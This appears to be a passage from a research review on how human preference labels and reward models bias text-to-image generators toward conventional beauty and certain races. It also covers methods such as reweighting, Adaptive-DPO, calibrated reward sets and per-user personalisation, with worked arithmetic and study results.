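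The bias extended to emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, then scored both versions against a prompt that described anger. BLIP scored the angry version higher 96% of the time, ImageReward 55% and HPSv3 19%.

Generators tuned with these scores can acquire the same bias. When a FLUX generator tuned with DanceGRPO for HPS v2.1 and CLIP scores was asked for unattractive features, its image matched the request better than the ordinary image did only about 36% of the time. It could still depict happy faces when asked, but it often made angry or sad people look neutral or cheerful.

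Guo and colleagues argue that most of the features they tested are matters of style, and that even blur can be deliberate, in reply to the objection that these images are merely flawed and developers are right to avoid them. Another objection is that most people want attractive images. Guo and colleagues accept attractive images as a default, but argue that the majority's taste shouldn't override an explicit request. Google's generator Nano Banana could make both conventionally attractive and deliberately unattractive images, so users may not have to give up one to get the other.

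Taylor and colleagues go further and oppose any universal score for beauty. They want developers to measure specific properties, such as photorealism, and let artists choose a generator that suits them. This would clarify what a score rewards, but someone must still decide what a generator should do with a prompt like "a cat". The experiments support the narrower demand that a generator should make an ugly picture when a user asks for one.

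### How much comes from the raters?

The best evidence that raters' taste affects quality labels comes from a study of attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real photograph they found more attractive above the other.

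This happened even when participants were told to rank the images by quality (p = 0.0018), and the effect was stronger when they were told to rank them by aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so better lighting, rather than their taste, might have raised both a photograph's rank and its attractiveness rating.

Mannering and colleagues edited 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time. Of all the features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore, MPS, HPS v2.1 and HPSv3 (0.49 to 0.68). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30) and outside the top five for CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics, neither of which was trained on choices between generated images. PickScore and HPS v2.1 both start from CLIP, so they probably acquired this bias in preference training.

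For race, the evidence about raters is weaker. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced bias from the labels in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic through reward models to video generators. Both datasets strongly favoured White people, the reward models amplified this, and tuning passed it on to the videos. Vision-language models identified sex and ethnicity in the videos, so their errors could affect the results.

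They also built preference datasets with different mixes of people to test whether developers could control the bias in the videos this way. Such an experiment can show that changing the data changes who appears, but not that the original raters preferred White people, because bias in the labels can also come from the candidate images.

Suppose a generator draws White people without visible faults 80% of the time, but Black people only 60% of the time. Raters who care only about faults, and choose at random when both images are equally good or bad, would pick the White person's image in

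0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 60%

of mixed pairs. A reward model could learn to favour White people from these labels, although the raters had no such preference.

HPS v2 and ImageReward both ranked images of Asian people lowest, even though their raters seem to have worked in Chinese. A simple preference among raters for people like themselves is therefore also a poor explanation for these rankings. The raters might still have preferred White faces, or the generators might have drawn White faces better.

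The raters' instructions and the prompts could explain much of the bias against unattractive images. The HPD v2 guide ranked clear differences in attractiveness above match to the prompt, and few of the prompts probably asked for ugliness, so HPS v2 had little chance to learn when ugliness was wanted. HPSv3's raters had to agree with professional artists on 80% of a test. Guo and colleagues point out that this test, together with the 95% confidence filter, removes the disagreements that would reveal unconventional tastes.

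The pretrained model behind a reward model, often called its backbone, also contributes. Optimising for CLIP, which had no preference training, turned a third of the images of Black people into images of White people. The figure was 8% for PickScore and 86% for HPS v2, although both start from CLIP models of the same size. The backbone therefore can't explain most of the difference between these two. That difference could come from the preference data, the training method, or how strongly each score changed the noise.

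Researchers could separate these causes by training three copies of one backbone on the same prompts and images but with different labels. Two copies would learn from the choices of two different rater pools given identical instructions. The third would learn from labels recording only which image had fewer visible faults, such as malformed hands. If the third copy favoured White people more than the untrained backbone did, uneven image quality would be enough to create the bias. If only the copies trained on people's choices did, the raters' preferences would be the likely cause, and a difference between those two copies would show that the choice of raters matters. Repeating the experiment with another backbone, and then with other prompts, would show how much the backbone and the prompts each contribute to the bias.

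## Which methods make alignment hold for more users?

Developers who want a generator to suit more people can change the rater pool, keep raters' disagreement in the reward model, adapt the generator to each user, or collect separate labels for each criterion. The choice depends on the goal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes between representing a range of views, adapting to one perspective, and matching the mix of views in a population. For an image generator, the first could mean offering four images in different styles, the second giving each user the style they like, and the third making 30% of images plain if 30% of people prefer plain ones.

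### Changing the rater pool

Recruiting raters by group brings in people whom an open website might miss, but it is expensive. Rastogi and colleagues needed about 32,000 ratings for their 30 demographic groups to cover 1,000 images.

If a few people supplied most of the labels, a developer can cap the number used from each person. Suppose two of ten raters gave 400 labels each and the other eight gave 25 each. By the formula given earlier, the effective number of raters is 3.1. A cap of 100 labels per rater raises it to 6.4 but discards 600 of the 1,000 labels. Giving the two busiest raters' labels a quarter of the usual weight achieves the same balance and keeps all the images in the training data.

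A developer can also reweight whole groups, using

weight = group's share of users / group's share of labels.

Suppose group A gave 800 labels and group B gave 200, but the developer expects equally many users from each. Weighting the groups equally gives each group A label a weight of 0.625 and each group B label a weight of 2.5. Chance errors in group B's labels then count for more, so the weighted data are only about as informative as 640 equally weighted labels. If three people gave all of group B's labels, those three have half the total influence.

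Reweighting can't satisfy two groups that want opposite things from a single output. In the earlier two-group example, members of group A choose a stylised image over a plain one 80% of the time, and members of group B do so 10% of the time. The table shows how often members of each group would get the image they would have chosen.

| Generator's output | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All stylised | 80% | 10% |
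| 75% stylised | 65% | 30% |
| 50% stylised | 50% | 50% |
| All plain | 20% | 90% |
| Stylised for A, plain for B | 80% | 90% |

Giving group A more weight moves the generator up the first four rows, and giving group B more weight moves it down. No weighting puts both groups above 50%, because group A gets there only if most images are stylised and group B only if most are plain. The last row requires the generator to have some information about the user.

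### Giving minority labels less weight

A label that contradicts the usual pattern may be a careless mistake or a sincere minority preference. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from Pick-a-Pic. In the first pair, the rater chose an image that was plainly worse and matched the prompt less well. For the second, the researchers asked 25 people to choose, and 18 chose one image and 7 the other.

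Adaptive-DPO reduces the influence of both kinds of label. It is a variant of Diffusion-DPO that needs only ordinary preference pairs, with no rater identities or repeated labels. It relies on models' tendency to learn the pattern in most labels before fitting the exceptions.

During training, the program keeps averaged copies of the generator from earlier steps. For each copy, it calculates ℓ, which measures how far tuning has shifted that copy towards the labelled winner and away from the loser. Then

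c = 1 − average of σ(ρℓ),

s = variance of ℓ across the copies,

weight = 1 / (1 + k · c · s).

A high c means the copies contradict the label, and a high s means they differ from each other. The researchers choose ρ and k. With k = 10, their setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with c · s = 0.1 counts half as much as one with c · s = 0. Zhang and colleagues call c "intra-annotator confidence" and s "inter-annotator stability", but both come from copies of the model and do not directly measure how consistent any rater is.

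To test the method, they reversed some of Pick-a-Pic's labels at random before tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the average ImageReward score of the generated images. The untuned model scored −0.15.

| Labels reversed | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO clearly handles random errors better. But randomly reversed labels resemble careless clicks much more than taste, since someone who dislikes glossy images will reject them consistently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently.

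The improvement with no reversed labels doesn't show whether the minority labels were careless or sincere. Reward models trained on pooled choices gave the scores, and ignoring minority labels should raise such scores in either case. Zhang and colleagues also relabelled Pick-a-Pic by a majority vote among the human label and four automatic scores. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO then scored 0.32, which is more than half of Adaptive-DPO's improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving the labels towards the consensus of existing scores. People in the minority, such as the seven who chose the less popular image, could easily like the tuned generator less.

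### Matching the split among raters

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do the opposite and try to reproduce the split. They train several reward models and give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The predicted share of raters who prefer image x to image y is the total weight of the reward models that score x higher. The set of models is pairwise calibrated if these predictions match the raters' actual shares, and the measure of failure is

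error = average of (predicted share − actual share)².

Suppose 59% of raters prefer image x to another image. A single reward model that scores x higher predicts that 100% of raters prefer it, for a squared error of 0.17. Two reward models that rank the images in opposite orders, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, predict 60%, for a squared error of 0.0001. The developer then tunes a separate generator on each reward model, so the minority's preference shapes one of them, whereas it would be lost with a single generator.

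The set of reward models can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters exactly, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters, this limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate one. They train one reward model on the raters' shares, train the next on the remaining error, recalculate the weights and repeat.

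This method requires several raters per pair but not their identities. Halpern and colleagues tested it on four text datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of people. A set of two to four reward models usually had a lower error than any single model that only picks a winner could achieve. This is a fairly weak baseline, since a single Bradley–Terry score also gives win probabilities between 0 and 100%. Halpern and colleagues did not test the method on images. HPDv3 has enough judgements per pair, but the 95% confidence filter that Ma and colleagues applied before training removes most of the disagreement the method needs.

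Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the generators: show one output from each, choose the generator that best matches a user's stated preference, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. They consider random picking especially useful for creative work such as image generation. In the example above, a minority user who receives one image has only a 40% chance of getting it from the preferred generator. If the user receives four images and the generator is picked independently for each, the chance that at least one comes from the preferred generator is 87%.

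The method may also preserve careless labels as if they reflected a real taste. If every careful rater prefers the same image in each pair but 20% of raters click at random, the labels split 90 to 10. A perfectly calibrated set of reward models could then include one, with a weight of 0.1, that always scores the worse image higher, and a generator tuned on that model would make images that nobody wants.

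Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove models that disagree very often with the population without adding much error. Removing this model would add only 0.01. But a sincere 10% minority with opposite tastes would produce the same labels, so the rule would remove its reward model too. Saravanan and colleagues showed that telling these cases apart requires repeated labels from the same people and a tie option.

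Knowing what share of people prefer each image in every pair also isn't enough to work out how many would rank each image first among four. Halpern and colleagues recommend collecting rankings to find this out. HPD v2's raters ranked four images at a time, so keeping the full rankings would preserve information that is lost by splitting them into pairs.

### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can also predict how likely each possible score is for one image. In *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), raters scored images in half-point steps from 1 to 5 on match to the prompt, realism, beauty and physical plausibility. A 27-billion-parameter model learned to reason about an image and then give a probability to each score. A 9-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce those probabilities without writing out the reasoning. In 89.6% of test pairs, the larger model gave the higher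 score to the image that people had rated higher. The smaller model did so in 88.6% of pairs.

Jin and colleagues explain that the probabilities in the model's "score distribution" describe its uncertainty rather than an observed split among raters. Most training images had only one score on each criterion. Uncertainty and disagreement can differ a lot. For example, a model might be unsure about an image on which everyone agrees.

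Tuning then uses only the average of the distribution. Suppose everyone would score one image 3, while half of people would score another 5 and the other half would score it 1. Both images average 3, so the generator gets the same reward for either. A developer who wanted to give people images they like a lot could instead reward the share of people expected to give a score of at least 4, which is zero for the first image and half for the second. This would require several human scores per image.

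Jin and colleagues also filtered out some disagreement before training. They used labels only from raters whose audited accuracy passed a threshold, and dropped the highest and lowest scores for each test image. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, professional raters preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's by a net 41.3 percentage points, or a win rate of about 71% if ties count as half a win. This is strong evidence that tuning improved the images for raters like these, but Jin and colleagues don't report results by group.

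### Conditioning the generator on a user's choices

A single generator can give different images to different users if it receives information about them along with the prompt. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, PPD, in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*. PPD requires rater identities, which Pick-a-Pic includes, and at least four preference pairs from each user.

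PPD works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads four of the user's pairs, each with its prompt and the user's choice. The program takes a set of numbers from inside the model, the user embedding, as a summary of the user's taste.
2. The program feeds this embedding to the generator Stable Cascade through new layers, alongside the existing layers that process the prompt.
3. Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss on each user's pairs together with that user's embedding. Only the new layers change.

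The generator adapts to a new user from four of their choices, without further training. During training, the program sometimes replaces the user's embedding with zeros, so the generator also works when it has no information about the user.

Dang and colleagues first tested PPD on three artificial users, whose choices came from CLIP, HPS v2 and an aesthetic predictor. When each user's model scored the images, PPD beat Diffusion-DPO trained without user information 56%, 80% and 87% of the time, respectively. PPD can therefore learn clearly different tastes when each user follows a fixed rule.

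For real users, the abstract reports an average win rate of 76% over the original Stable Cascade, while the results section reports 78% for users absent from training and 83% for users included in it. All these figures come from GPT-4o, which was given four of each user's choices and predicted which new image that user would prefer. The users, who came from Pick-a-Pic, never saw the new images themselves. When Dang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on existing pairs, its predictions matched the users' real choices 83% of the time, excluding pairs where its answer changed with the order of the images.

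The comparison with the original generator also mixes personalisation with general improvement, since preference training could have improved the images for everyone. Comparing each user's image with one made for somebody else would separate the two effects.

Other methods personalise the reward model and leave the generator alone. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes one that gives each user a set of weights over existing scores:

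user's score = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …,

where each r is an existing score and each λ is that user's weight for it. The learned weights predicted about 90% of new choices by five artificial users, but those choices followed the same formula. Real users may care about something that none of the scores measures, and then no set of weights will capture it. The method in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) is less restricted. A vision-language model writes down why the user might have preferred the winners in a few pairs, works out that user's criteria and applies them to new images.

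### PAMELA

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset collected to study differences between people. It contains about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people rated the images on a slider from bad to excellent. Fifteen people rated each image, and each person rated about 365 images on average. The rating platform also recorded each person's age, gender and nationality.

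The predictor combines the image, the prompt, the user's demographic details and a user embedding learned from past ratings. A new user has no learned embedding, so the method builds one from 15 images that the user has rated. It averages the representations of those images, giving more weight to higher-rated ones, then finds the five training users with the most similar averages and blends their embeddings.

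For 27 people who gave no training ratings, the predictor correctly ordered 66.3% of image pairs, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. This small lead may not all come from personalisation, because the predictor also trained on PAMELA's other images and ratings, while HPSv3 did not. Comparing the predictor with the same predictor without user information would better measure how much knowing the user helps.

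Pairs on which users disagreed are a more direct test. If users split evenly on a pair, a single score for all users is right half the time. On pairs with disagreement, the predictor was right 61.4% of the time for users in the training data but only 55.2% for new users. Maerten and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing and acknowledge that strong disagreement remains difficult. However, a single score could also beat 50% when users split unevenly, by matching the majority's preference.

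Some of the errors come from pairs of images that the user liked almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues excluded pairs with similar ratings, overall accuracy rose to nearly 80%. The slider records even a tiny difference as a preference, so counting near-equal ratings as ties makes the test fairer.

The predictor was then used to guide image generation. In each of up to five rounds, a language model proposed 20 rewordings of a prompt, FLUX.2-dev generated an image from each, and the program kept the best-scoring prompt for the next round. Six users compared the results in 7,650 pairs. The last column shows expected win rates over the image from the original prompt, calculated from the published ratings.

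| How the program chose the prompt | Elo rating | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, for this user | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA, for another user | 1038 | 53% |
| Original prompt | 1016 | 50% |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, an automatic quality score | 922 | 37% |

Nearly half of the gain also appeared in images made for another user, so that part reflects general appeal. An image made for the user would beat one made for another user about 54% of the time. This is direct human evidence that personalisation helped, which PPD's study lacks. However, all six users were already in the training data.

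Maerten and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of users in the same age range, which gives a rough profile for someone who hasn't rated any images. The predictor favoured more saturated images for younger people. The researchers take this as evidence that common reward models reflect the tastes of particular dominant groups. The experiment shows a pattern in PAMELA's predictor, but it can't show whose tastes shaped the other models, because the researchers didn't examine those models' raters.

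### Separate labels for separate criteria

Some disagreement disappears when raters judge one thing at a time. Suppose two users agree that image x deserves 4 for beauty and 2 for match to the prompt, while image y deserves 2.5 and 4. If beauty has weight w and match has weight 1 − w, the scores are

x: 2 + 2w and y: 4 − 1.5w.

Image x wins if the weight w is above 0.57. A user who wants a decorative picture may choose x and one who needs an accurate diagram may choose y, even though they agree on every rating. With a single overall label, their choices are recorded as a conflict, while separate labels would let each user set the weight.

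MPS, one of the reward models compared earlier, uses this approach. Its training separates aspects such as aesthetics, match to the prompt and detail, according to Maerten and colleagues. The rubric rewards described earlier serve a similar purpose.

Separate labels for each criterion don't help if people disagree about the same criterion. If one person finds watercolours beautiful and another finds them dull, their labels for beauty will still conflict. Someone must also decide how much each criterion counts.

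Training may require combining the criteria even if the data keep them apart. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on public space, describes tuning SDXL on criteria that a community had defined. Raters could give a neutral answer, but direct preference optimisation needs one winner per pair, so the training data had to reduce several judgements to a single label. The dissertation therefore reports neutral judgements separately in its tests and treats them as a possible reason for more discussion.

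### Objections to personalisation

An obvious objection to these methods is the amount of computation they require. The method of Halpern and colleagues needs a training run for each reward model and another for each generator. PAMELA's prompt search can require 100 images for one request. PPD needs less computation because all users share a generator. A developer could also collect repeated labels for only a random sample of pairs, which would show where disagreement is common enough to justify more work.

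Privacy is harder to deal with, because data that reveal taste can also reveal identity. Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of 300 users a PPD embedding came from. The right person was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. They present this as evidence that the embeddings capture individual differences, but Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so the classifier may have relied on what they asked for instead of what they liked. Either way, four choices can help identify someone. A developer could keep the embedding on the user's device, or use the method of Halpern and colleagues, which doesn't require knowing who gave which label.

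Most people will also supply very little data. If a user prefers muted colours 80% of the time and chooses between a muted and a vivid image four times, there is an 18% chance that they will pick the muted one no more than twice. With 15 choices, the chance that they will pick the vivid image more often is below 1%. Using data from similar users, as PAMELA's predictor does, reduces this problem. But it works badly for people with few similar users in the data, who may be the people ordinary training already serves worst.

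A final objection is that some limits should not depend on users' tastes. A user's enjoyment of sexualised images of real people does not justify generating them. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward models partly because extreme personalisation can reinforce prejudice and create echo chambers. They also note that matching the population isn't always appropriate on highly contested subjects, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

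Developers can keep such limits outside the personalised score, for example with a veto that applies however appealing an image is. They still have to decide where the limits lie. Rastogi and colleagues found that groups differ in what they consider harmful, so shared limits based on a narrow pool of raters could be unrepresentative even if images were perfectly personalised to each user's taste.

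### Testing on new people

Researchers should hold out raters as well as images to test whether a method works for people outside the rater pool. PAMELA's predictor, for example, lost more than half of its advantage over chance on conflicting pairs when the users were new.

Maerten and colleagues trained on data from 156 people, validated on data from 16 others and tested on data from a further 27. The test images were also all new. Dang and colleagues separated Pick-a-Pic's users in a similar way. This split isn't possible with HPD v2, which doesn't identify its raters.

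A personalised method usually needs a few labels from each test user. Researchers should exclude those labels from the score, then ask the same users to judge newly generated images, including some made for other people and some made without user information. An AI judge can help choose which images to test, but it can't replace the users' own answers.

An average can hide a method's failure for some groups of users. If a reward model is right 70% of the time for four fifths of users and 50% of the time for the rest, its average accuracy is 66%, even though it does no better than chance for one user in five. Researchers should define the groups before testing and report each group's results and size, since a search through many small groups will find some large differences by accident.

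The number of people limits how precise these results can be. If accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 3.6 points for a group of five, 1.5 for 27 people, and 0.8 for a group of 100. Having each person judge more images does not reduce these errors. A study comparing groups should therefore spend most of its budget on recruiting more people, once each person has judged enough images to give a stable result.
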